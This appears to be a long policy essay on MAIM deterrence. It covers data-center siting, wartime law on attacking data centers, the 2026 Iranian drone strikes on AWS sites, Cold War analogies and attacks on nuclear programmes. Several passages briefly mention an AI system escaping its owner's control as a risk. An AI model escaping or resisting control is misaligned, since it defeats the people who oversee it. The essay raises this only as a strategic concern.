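The Minuteman missile fields are a better precedent. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* lists distance from population centers as one of three main reasons for putting them there. The others were the short route over the North Pole to the Soviet Union and the extra warning of an attack by submarines off the coast. But *To Defend and Deter* (Lonnquest and Winkler, 1996), a study for the Defense Department, attributes the choice of sites to the missiles' range and the distance to their targets. The Air Force had planned to base its first Minuteman squadron on the California coast. Then engineers found a flaw that cut the missile's range from 6,300 to 4,300 miles, so the Air Force moved the squadron 600 miles north to Montana.

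Montana also had plenty of thinly populated land, so the missiles could be spread out for protection. Hallsell (2021), in *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*, explains that the builders kept silos at least 3.5 miles apart so that a single Soviet warhead could not destroy two. Under MAIM, remote land is supposed to protect the surrounding population while leaving the data center exposed to attack.

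The Air Force put other missiles close to cities. According to the National Park Service, it based 18 Titan II missiles each at Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock. In June 1960 it announced the first Tucson sites, which were 20 to 35 miles from the city. James McDonald, a physicist at the University of Arizona, warned that the prevailing winds would carry fallout from an attack on the silos into Tucson, and he wanted all the silos east of the city. An Air Force colonel replied that "the closeness of Titans to Tucson is immaterial", because the local bomber base had already made the city a prime target for ten years, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

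The colonel was right that a city with other targets in it gains little in a general war from moving one of them away, and this also applies to data centers. Moving a data center away helps if it is the only thing the attacker wants to hit, as in the attacks MAIM envisages. Such an attack would probably use conventional weapons, so the data center would not have to be very remote. Twenty miles was uncomfortably close given the risk of nuclear fallout, but it is far more than enough to protect residents from a drone or conventional missile aimed at a data center.

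Avoiding a misunderstanding is harder, because some of the emptiest land in the United States holds nuclear missile silos. The Malmstrom missile field covers 13,800 square miles of central Montana, and the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, lists a 7.2-gigawatt data center campus in Montana among the largest projects under development. Missiles flying towards a data center near silos could look like the start of a nuclear first strike. That mistake would be worse than the one city avoidance is meant to prevent, so a sensible rule would keep data centers away from silos too.

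### When may an army attack a private data center?

The laws of war contain a similar duty. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers wars between states. As far as feasible, states that have joined it must avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas and try to move civilians away from such objectives, under Article 58. China, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain have joined. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that customary law still obliges them to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control.

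The duty to separate civilians from military objectives applies to a data center only if the data center is a military objective. To qualify under the law, it must make an effective contribution to military action, usually through its present or planned use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. The building itself has to serve the military, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. Storing intelligence or running AI for military planning would count as serving the military. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt about the building's status must treat it as civilian.

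Once a data center passes the test, the whole building becomes a target, even if most of its servers belong to shops and banks. An attacker may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects, but states disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside the building counts as part of that harm. The United States and Israel don't count it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would.

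A strike under MAIM would have trouble meeting this standard. The attacker would be worried about what a project might become, but a Harvard manual that Just Security cites counts only a real, observable contribution, not one the attacker imagines. A company's data center would probably not meet the standard if it were training a model that no army yet had a use for. A data center that already ran military AI could meet it, though for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. In peacetime, the attacker would also have to justify its use of force under the UN Charter, and fear of a rival's future lead is a weak justification. A government that thought its survival was at stake might attack anyway, but it would then find it harder to keep its allies.

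Moving a data center to the desert follows the spirit of Article 58, but it also makes an attack easier to defend in court, because with fewer civilians nearby, the attacker can more easily argue that the harm was not excessive. The move does not change whether the data center is a military objective.

### Cheap power is already drawing data centers out of town

The Modern War Institute reports that companies plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Besides the Montana campus, it lists an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a proposed 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station.

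Not all the AI sites built or under construction are so isolated. Meta chose Richland Parish in Louisiana, which has about 20,000 residents, for its largest campus. The first site of Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, is in Abilene, Texas, a city of about 130,000 people some 150 miles west of Fort Worth. But xAI put its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, which has about 600,000. The densest cluster of data centers of any kind is in Northern Virginia, where *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) counts more than 300, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. Many of them run ordinary cloud services and would be of little interest to a rival worried about superintelligence. But an attack on any of them would be hard to distinguish from an attack on the American capital.

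Since 2022, China's official "East Data, West Computing" programme has steered data centers from the crowded coast towards inland provinces with cheaper power, such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. It keeps some hubs near Beijing, Shanghai and the southern coast for work that needs fast responses. Outsiders know much less about which of these sites train frontier models. The largest project in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Even if a small country puts a data center outside its towns, the site will be within range of a neighbour's drones.

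Companies have chosen where to build data centers mainly for commercial reasons. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the main ones. A large AI site may need gigawatts of electricity, and in some parts of the United States a connection to the grid takes years, so developers increasingly build their own power plants. They also need land, permits and skilled workers. Residents object to higher electricity prices, heavy water use and the small number of jobs, and some American counties have imposed moratoriums. Suburbs also fought to keep the Sentinel missile defence system away, but nobody in these counties seems worried about becoming a target.

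However, network delay gives companies that answer customers' questions in real time a reason to put their chips near those customers. Training depends much less on location, and the same should be true of an intelligence recursion, since thousands of AI researchers working on their own successors would not be serving customers. The projects that rivals would most want to sabotage are thus the easiest to build far from cities. A rule that kept these projects away from cities would mostly require what companies already had reason to do, while a rule for all data centers would slow down many useful services for little benefit.

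### Remote buildings still serve cities

A data center can be a hundred miles from the nearest city and still share a power supply with it. The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centers. If such a plant also supplies homes and hospitals, the attack would harm the people whom building far from cities was supposed to protect. Even a strike on the data center alone could disrupt the grid. According to Balents, grid operators warn that the grid was never built to cope with the sudden loss of one massive facility. A data center with its own power plant that supplies no one else largely avoids both problems. The Utah design comes close to this, although its developers presumably chose it for speed and cost.

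Civilians also depend on the computing itself. On 20 October 2025, a fault at an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). The customers who lost service lived far from the building, so putting it in a remote area would not have helped them.

### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

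A little over four months after the software fault in Virginia, drones disrupted service for Amazon's customers in the Gulf. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired missiles and drones at targets across the region in response. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company. Another drone came down near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the strike in the UAE the first known case in which military action had disrupted a data center run by a major American technology company.

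AWS first said that "objects" had struck a data center, "creating sparks and fire", and that the fire department had shut off the power, according to 404 Media. On 2 March the company attributed the damage to drones. It said the strikes had "caused structural damage, disrupted power delivery to our infrastructure" and led to firefighting, according to the statement reproduced in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Water from the firefighting did further damage. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved".

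AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that one accident should not disable two of them. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can normally survive the loss of either. The strikes crippled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, along with one in Bahrain, and Abuwasel (2026) notes that this defeated the standard precautions. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD were among the banks that reported outages, and NDTV also lists the payments firm Hubpay and the ride-hailing company Careem. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), AWS acknowledged that government bodies had lost services too.

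In September AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports a second Iranian attack on the Bahrain data center on 21 July and a published list of 29 further technology targets in the region.

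Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the data centers in March "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that the law requires an attacker to establish a target's military role before attacking it. AWS sells cloud services to the American military, but no public evidence shows that any army was using these buildings. The United States normally requires its contractors to keep government data on American soil or on military bases. If no army was using the data centers or was about to, the strikes were illegal.

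The governments involved retaliated and looked for protection. The United States struck an Iranian data center, according to Goldman, and SMEX, a digital rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two in Tehran. By September the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, suggested that further building in the region might require "missile defense on data centers", Fortune (2026) reported. MAIM asks states to forgo both burial and missile defence, but the idea of protecting data centers in such ways became respectable within days of the first attack.

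The strikes are weak evidence about deterrence between superpowers, because Iran was already at war and was trying to hurt American companies and their hosts, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They are better evidence about the harm to civilians, which in public accounts came mostly through lost services. A bank's customers in Dubai would have lost access to their accounts wherever in the UAE the servers had been. Backups in another country would have helped them more than moving the servers away from the city.

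Keeping different users' work apart would also help protect civilians. Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which keeps sensitive military documents in a separate data center. When North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. By analogy, an attack on a frontier AI project that shared no building, power plant or network with ordinary customers would do much less harm to civilians than an attack on one that was only far from a city.

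### A safer target may be a more tempting one

Moving a data center away from a city also makes it easier for a rival to decide to attack. In the model of that decision, K stands for what the rival would lose by attacking. If killing thousands of city dwellers would bring sanctions, lost allies and a demand for revenge, K is smaller for a data center in the desert. Suppose sabotage is 60 percent likely to work and the rival fears a harm of 100 from a dangerous project. With a K of 20, the rival attacks only if it thinks the chance that the project is dangerous is above one in three. If K falls to 10, that threshold falls to one in six. The rival would then attack a harmless project that it thought was 30 percent likely to be dangerous, though it would have left the same project alone in the suburbs.

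K probably wouldn't fall by half in practice if the target were on a superpower's own soil. Most of what deters China from firing missiles at Texas is the prospect of war with the United States, which would remain even if the target were far from any city. The Modern War Institute similarly judges that data centers inside the United States or China have some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Covert sabotage would usually kill few people wherever the data center was, so remote siting hardly changes the deterrent against it.

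A higher chance of attack can still be worth accepting if each attack does much less harm. Suppose that moving a data center doubles the chance of a strike from 5 to 10 percent but cuts the deaths at the site from 1,000 to 10. If that were all, the move would cut expected deaths from 50 to 1. But a strike might also start a war. Let r be the chance that it does, and suppose that the war would kill a million people. Expected deaths are then

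chance of attack × (deaths at the site + r × 1,000,000).

| Site | Chance of attack | Deaths at the site | r | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a city | 5% | 1,000 | 2% | 1,050 |
| Remote, same risk of war | 10% | 10 | 2% | 2,001 |
| Remote, lower risk of war | 10% | 10 | 0.5% | 501 |

The numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement depends on. When war is the main danger, the lives saved near the data center barely change the expected death toll, so a move that doubles the chance of an attack has to cut r by about half to break even. It might, because a country whose citizens are unharmed is under less pressure to retaliate and less likely to mistake the strike for the start of a larger attack. Nobody has good evidence of how large that effect would be, and a country that believed it was losing the race to superintelligence might care more about the chips than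 about the casualties.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that a lower K is partly intended. A state planning a bid for dominance will not take a threat seriously if carrying it out would mean a massacre, so the threat is more credible when a rival could hit the target without causing one. To protect harmless projects, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on transparency to lower suspicion and on better cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary. Keeping data centers in cities to discourage attack would also mean using the residents as a shield, which few governments would want to defend in public.

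On moral grounds, this is a strong answer. But it works for harmless projects only if inspectors can show that they are harmless, and the tools for that are not ready. Companies are already moving to rural areas, so for some years rivals could have less reason to hold back from attacking a data center while remaining just as suspicious of it.

### Data centers on someone else's territory

For an American company, the most thorough way to keep an AI project away from American cities is to build it abroad. Brookings says the attractions include plentiful energy, fast permits, subsidies and investment from the Gulf states. It also warns that a foreign government would gain legal powers over the data center and political leverage over the United States, which might have to promise to defend the site. Insurance has become another obstacle, with Goldman reporting that the cost of covering data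 centers is rising rapidly and that some insurers are unwilling to take the risk.

Moving data centers abroad does not remove the danger from attack, because another country's people then live next to the target. It may even increase the danger, because a rival can strike a data center in a smaller country without attacking the American homeland. Iran's drones damaged American property in the Gulf and also brought Iran into armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain, which had no say in how AWS used its servers. A frontier AI project in the region would be exposed to local conflicts as well as to the standoff between the United States and China.

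A rival can also put pressure on the country that hosts a data center, which is less drastic than a missile strike. The Modern War Institute suggests that in a wider conflict China might press Malaysia to cut American companies off from the data centers they are building in Johor, next to Singapore. A supporter of MAIM might welcome a way to stop a project without an attack, but the American companies and their government would have strong reason to keep their most advanced work elsewhere.

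Data centers far from cities can also be closer to an enemy. Finland is building them as far north as Lapland, and the institute expects Russia to look for ways to threaten sites in the far north of Europe. Taiwan is building new ones in the south, away from crowded Taipei. Most analysts expect that a Chinese invasion would concentrate on the capital and the major ports, but a cluster of advanced AI chips in the south would give China a reason to land there too.

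## Does Cold War experience favour vulnerable AI projects or protected ones?

The ABM Treaty deliberately kept cities vulnerable, whereas MAIM would deliberately keep the AI projects themselves vulnerable. Some strategists think this difference makes the Cold War an argument against MAIM. The superpowers took great care to protect the weapons that deterred an attack, and these strategists want governments to protect their AI similarly. Attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran are also relevant because the attackers, like saboteurs under MAIM, wanted to stop a project before it produced a weapon.

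### Exposed cities and exposed projects

| | ABM Treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Cities and industry | The most advanced AI projects |
| Protected | Missiles in silos and submarines | Each side's means of sabotage, and cities if data centers are far away |
| Limited | Missile defences | Measures that make AI projects hard to sabotage |
| Trigger for a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for AI dominance, before any attack |

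Both superpowers developed new missiles under the treaty without provoking an attack, whereas under MAIM research alone can provoke one. The attacker therefore acts on a forecast of what the research will produce, and the forecast may be wrong.

The targets threatened in nuclear deterrence were also separate from the weapons that posed the danger. Destroying Leningrad would have punished the Soviet Union without disarming it. A frontier data center is both valuable to its owner and dangerous to the owner's rival, so sabotage removes the danger directly, but it is a mild punishment. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a government loses about as much by giving up an AI programme as by having it sabotaged. Backing away from superintelligence saves it little more than some buildings and the cost of replacing them, whereas backing away from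 nuclear war saves its cities. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that races regardless, because threats tied to the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones.

MAIM has something like a secure second strike. The reader who defended it in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article sees no reason why sabotaging a rival's AI project would generally stop the rival from sabotaging the attacker's. Missiles, spies and military hackers can keep working after a data center is destroyed. Suppose the leading state is a year ahead and sets its rival back by another year. If the rival then sets the leader back by a year, the leader is again one year ahead but has lost a data center. This argument holds only while a state can carry out sabotage without its best AI. If the most effective hacking tools came from the frontier project, an attack on the project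 would also weaken its owner's ability to retaliate.

### Does MAIM turn nuclear deterrence upside down?

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks that supporters of MAIM have misread the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make the threat of striking first a permanent part of the relationship. Mazarr admits that both superpowers explored weapons and plans suited to a first strike, but says that their political leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

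Green's history of the 1970s makes that last claim look too confident, since Green found American leaders who never trusted MAD to last. But Mazarr's main point still holds, because neither superpower found a first strike it was willing to try. Better weapons also make MAD less stable, by making first strikes more reliable, but they strengthen MAIM, which depends on sabotage that works.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this description but deny that it matters. They say the original paper used the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and based its argument on the features of AI. They add that MAD has survived considerable strain on its own assumptions. They think critics should judge MAIM as a way to stop dangerous projects early, and that the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme is a better comparison than MAD.

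This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks MAIM must fail because it differs from MAD. But it also means supporters cannot count the decades without nuclear war as evidence that MAIM would work. If MAIM is a policy of early disruption, the evidence for it has to come from other cases of early disruption.

### Seven conditions for nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and ask whether MAIM meets them.

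| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | Missing; AI advances in small steps |
| Visible threat | Each side can see missiles coming | Missing; projects may be hidden or hard to assess |
| Known attacker | The victim knows whom to strike | Missing; AI may help attackers disguise themselves |
| Surviving means of retaliation | Very likely | Unclear |
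| Effective retaliation | The attacker cannot stop it | Unclear; the owner may rebuild or train elsewhere |
| Control of the weapon | Nuclear weapons stay inert until someone launches them | Unclear; an AI system might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all this | Missing so far |

On this scoring, MAIM fails four conditions and may fail the other three. But the reader who defended MAIM noticed that parts of the list concern attacks carried out by AI, whereas MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney worry, for example, about whom to punish when a swarm of autonomous machines attacks. A government whose data center was hit by a missile would usually know where the missile came from.

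Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that MAIM does not require two of the conditions, a known attacker and a surviving means of retaliation. A state sabotages a project because it sees an imminent threat, so it does not have to survive an attack first or work out who launched one.

The other conditions are harder to dismiss. Sabotage must be effective under MAIM, as retaliation must be under MAD, and the same doubts about rebuilding and moving elsewhere apply. Red lines and visibility matter more under MAIM than under MAD, since the saboteur has to recognise a dangerous project before it has harmed anyone. A system that might escape its owner's control is more dangerous than an inert weapon, but that danger also strengthens rivals' motive to stop the project. Wildeford and Delaney share the fear of an AI catastrophe in which everyone loses.

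Hendrycks and Khoja may also be too quick to dismiss the need for attribution. They want states to use limited sabotage to show growing discomfort with a rival's project before escalating. A project owner who mistakes the sabotage for an equipment fault learns nothing from it, and one who blames Russia for something China did may change the wrong policy. The threat can work without attribution if the owner already knows that several rivals object to the same activity. But bargaining over how to end the sabotage is much harder if the owner doesn't know who is responsible.

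States also have opposite interests in attribution depending on whether they expect to attack or be attacked. A saboteur who hopes to avoid retaliation wants to stay anonymous. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers it plainly desirable to be able to identify covert attackers, because a state can then punish attacks that it cannot block. A government that improved its attribution to make its AI projects safer would weaken the kind of sabotage that MAIM's supporters prefer.

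### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, rests on a different forecast of how superintelligence will arrive. He expects many small steps, with AI becoming superhuman in some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make new products, so even a large lead in AI would take years to become a large lead in power. On this forecast, neither country would reach a single moment when it could impose its will on the other.

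Mazarr expects a different kind of trouble along the way. A small group might use AI to design a lethal pathogen or attack a power grid, or an AI system might cause serious damage on its own. He thinks such incidents could begin soon and that few of the deliberate ones would come from other great powers. Bombing Chinese data centers would do little to stop, for example, an American terrorist with a capable model.

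Mazarr's four-part strategy begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. Washington could adopt this as official doctrine, make its own posture more transparent, and work with Beijing against dangers both fear, such as terrorists making biological weapons. It could also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that its lead looks less like a means of subjugating others. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

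Intelligence would have to fill some of the gap. The United States would try to learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and set up ways to detect misuse and loss of control early. Mazarr thinks tracking uneven progress in AI will eventually matter more than tracking rival armies. The United States would also keep investing in AI and its practical uses to avoid falling decisively behind, since a government in that position might do something desperate.

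Resilience is the most important part of Mazarr's proposal, and it has two aims. The first is to protect the AI industry from attack by hiding, dispersing, hardening and defending it, with enough spare capacity to carry on after losses. The second is to prepare the whole of society for AI-related shocks, with much stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, trained citizens, disaster recovery plans, and practice in running essential services when some systems are down. Mazarr also includes work on keeping AI systems under control. As his equivalent of a secure second strike, he wants the country to keep many ways of retaliating, so that no attacker could expect a superintelligence to let it strike without retaliation.

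The plan has two advantages over MAIM. A state can start most of it alone, and much of it would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived. For example, a hospital that can keep running during a cyberattack is useful whoever launched the attack. But if both countries hide and disperse their projects, each will know less about the other, which partly conflicts with Mazarr's aim of better intelligence and more openness. Parity is also hard to agree on, because each government will want a margin for error, which its rival may see as an attempt to pull ahead.

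Cold War practice suggests that an AI project could be both well defended and open to view. Missile silos were hard to destroy, but satellites could see and count them. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to be visible and vulnerable, whereas the weapons that kept the nuclear peace were often protected as well as visible. The parallel is weaker for submarines, which were valuable because nobody could find them.

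Mazarr's plan also departs from the Cold War bargain by seeking to protect society as thoroughly as possible, a difference he does not discuss. The ABM Treaty left society exposed, on the theory that a country able to protect its people might be more willing to start a war. Ordinary resilience measures, such as better cybersecurity and disaster planning, are unlikely to upset the nuclear balance because they would not save a city from a nuclear warhead. But if the programme grew to include an effective national missile defence, it would revive the problem that the treaty addressed, and a rival might then fear American resilience as much as an American superintelligence.

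### AGI Rideout

In April 2026, two other RAND researchers published a plan with a similar purpose, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They worry that states could race all-out to build AGI because they believe the first to succeed will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond, so a force that can do this does not have to fire on the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to reach the same position with AI, where a rival's breakthrough or an attack on American data centers would be serious but would not force a hasty decision.

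Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is mainly for the United States to make its AI companies, data centers and suppliers more resilient, and to develop ways to counter new military uses of AI as its rivals produce them. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique published on a blog, the plan would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, working with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. Its measures include hardening, dispersal, spare capacity and protection for important staff. Frelinger and Mueller reportedly consider all this relatively cheap. The blogger doubts it, because new agencies often slow decisions and engineers who work on protection are unavailable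 for research.

The critique also sets out their case against relying on a sprint to AGI. A sprint pays off only if the United States gets there first, the benefits arrive quickly, rivals do not attack in the meantime, the advantage lasts, and American society copes with the disruption. Each assumption may be plausible alone. But if each had an 80 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be

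0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. The assumptions are probably not independent, since a state that gets large benefits quickly is more likely to keep its advantage. Even so, a strategy that needs all of them is riskier than any one of them makes it appear.

The blogger's main objection is that protecting a project cannot offset some of the advantages a rival might gain. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country that had protected its data centers might still fall too far behind to catch up. Hardened silos let the United States live with a growing Soviet arsenal because a few hundred surviving warheads were enough to deter an attack, however many the Soviets had. A second-best AI may not provide a similar minimum deterrent. The objection is weaker against the plan's countermeasures than against protecting data centers, because a country that fell behind in AI would still have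 submarines, missiles and whatever new defences it had built.

The blogger also finds a contradiction in the plan's reliance on intelligence. Frelinger and Mueller criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is about to reach AGI, yet they want a new agency to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time to respond. These tasks differ more than the blogger allows. A new drone or submarine sensor has to be built and tested, which spies and satellites may notice, while a model can reach AGI without any change in the building that houses it. The difference is smaller for cyberweapons, which are software and may leave no sign before their first use.

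### Would a protected project look like a bid for dominance?

American officials might harden an AI project because they fear an attack, but the *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could see the same measures as preparation for a technological monopoly or for war.

Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is less worried about protection. He argues that most ways of protecting AI, unlike new bombers or missiles, add little to a country's power to attack others and so pose little threat, though they may make companies somewhat less efficient. He also doubts that deliberate vulnerability is practical for the United States. American AI is large and has many duplicate parts, and private companies own most of it, so making enough of it vulnerable to reassure China would be difficult both physically and politically.

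Mueller and the supporters of MAIM are partly talking about different targets. The whole American AI industry would be hard to cripple, but a rival might need to stop only the project closest to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that projects are vulnerable today could be true of the leading project even if Mueller is right about the industry.

They also disagree about what an AI project resembles. Hardened silos reassured strategists because they protected weapons meant for retaliation, but a hardened factory making weapons for a disarming first strike would have alarmed them. Similarly, protecting an advanced AI project should make both sides calmer if the project mainly gives its owner the means to recover from an attack and retaliate, but if it will mainly produce a way to disarm everyone else, protection gives the owner time to finish. Cold War experience does not show which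 of these a particular project will be, and one project could easily be both.

James Fearon, in another chapter of the same collection, gives a reason to think that rivals could tolerate a protected project. He thinks AGI is unlikely to make anyone confident of destroying a well-designed nuclear force. Defenders can use decoys, move their weapons unpredictably and isolate control systems from outside networks, and an attacker could never test the whole operation in advance. Even near-perfect missile defence would leave other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. A country behind in AI could therefore spend its money on protecting its nuclear forces, without attacking the leader's data centres.

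Fearon's approach is closer to what the superpowers did during the Cold War than hardening AI or leaving it exposed. Each side tolerated the other's research because it had secured its own ability to retaliate. The approach carries risks, and Fearon accepts that AI might lead states to build more nuclear weapons or control them in more dangerous ways. It also does nothing to stop a project from losing control of its AI, whereas sabotage might. Someone who mainly fears domination has good reason to follow Cold War practice and protect the means of retaliation. But the nuclear precedent is much less helpful to someone who mainly fears loss of control, because a protected project with the wrong goals would be harder for outsiders to stop.

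The idea of deliberate vulnerability reappears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* as part of a much larger bargain. In this scenario, which is also a policy proposal, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and enters "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". States would accept vulnerability alongside shared research and a common delay, so no leader would give up its protection while others tried to overtake it. This is closer to the ABM Treaty, where both sides accepted limits together, than to a standoff that begins with threats, but governments would have to agree on far more than Nixon and Brezhnev did.

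### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes?

Wildeford and Delaney mention in a footnote that the five recognised nuclear powers may own nuclear weapons and cross a red line only by using one, while almost everyone else crosses it by building one. MAIM would apply the stricter rule, against building, to superintelligence, even among great powers. The best evidence for how that rule works comes from cases in which governments attacked nuclear programmes.

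On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak research reactor, which French engineers were building near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, although the reactor was poorly suited to that purpose and France could have cut off its fuel. Two months later, American intelligence analysts judged that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's nuclear research but might have increased its interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). The raid and the war with Iran also ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear companies, through which outsiders had been able to observe the programme.

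In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid forced Iraq to take a slower, more difficult technical route, and the secret programme wasted a great deal of effort, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, quote her conclusion that the most important effect was "a transformation and intensification" of the Iraqi effort. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, likewise says that the raid pushed the programme into secrecy and made Saddam Hussein want nuclear weapons more. Inspectors uncovered the extent of the work only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the war and the inspections ended it.

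Osirak shows that an attack can delay a project and speed it up at the same time. Let T be the number of years a project still needs, d the years of work that an attack destroys, and m the factor by which the owner then increases its effort. The project now needs

(T + d) ÷ m years.

Suppose that an attack destroys three years of work and the owner responds by working 1.5 times as fast. If the project had ten years to go, it now has 13 years of work left, which will take about 8.7 years at the faster pace, so the attack has brought the bomb closer. If it had only one year to go, it now has four years of work left, which will take about 2.7 years, so the attack has delayed the bomb by 20 months. An early attack is therefore more likely to backfire than a late one. This is mildly encouraging for MAIM, since its supporters want to stop a project near the end, when the owner may already be spending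 as fast as it can. But a saboteur who waits that long has little time to try again if the attack fails.

Israel's bombing of a secret Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 had a better result for the attacker. Syria cleared the site, and outsiders have found no sign that it rebuilt the reactor. Syria had relied on North Korean help for a single large facility and had few means of starting again alone. The United States or China, with many data centers and its own engineers, would be much better able to rebuild, so Syria is a poor guide to how either would respond.

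Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, is a closer parallel to the covert sabotage that MAIM's supporters favour. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years. Stuxnet did not start a war, and international inspectors kept visiting Natanz. After years of sanctions and negotiations, Iran agreed to limit enrichment in an interim deal in November 2013 and a longer-term one in 2015.

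Stuxnet caused less trouble than an air raid, which supports the preference for covert methods. But it is weak evidence that sabotage deters. For months the Iranians did not know why their machines were failing, and an owner who does not know that a project has been attacked has no reason to abandon it. To deter a rival, a government has to let it know that its project is at risk, which conflicts with the secrecy that saboteurs want so that they can keep doing damage.

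In June 2025 Israel and the United States turned to open force. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and on 22 June American aircraft hit three of them, including an enrichment plant at Fordow that Iran had built inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. In July Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade. The strikes did not settle the conflict, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

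| Attack | Did it delay the programme? | Did it end it? | Did it hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Disputed; it forced Iraq onto a slower route | No | Yes |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Yes | Apparently | The reactor was already secret |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Perhaps, by up to two years | No | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Yes, by months to two years | Not by early 2026 | Partly |

Delaying a nuclear weapons programme by a year or two is a modest achievement, because the knowledge needed to build the weapons remains. The same delay could matter more in AI. If the leader is only a few months ahead, losing a year would put its rival in front or give both governments time to negotiate. Since Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, they could count such a delay as a success.

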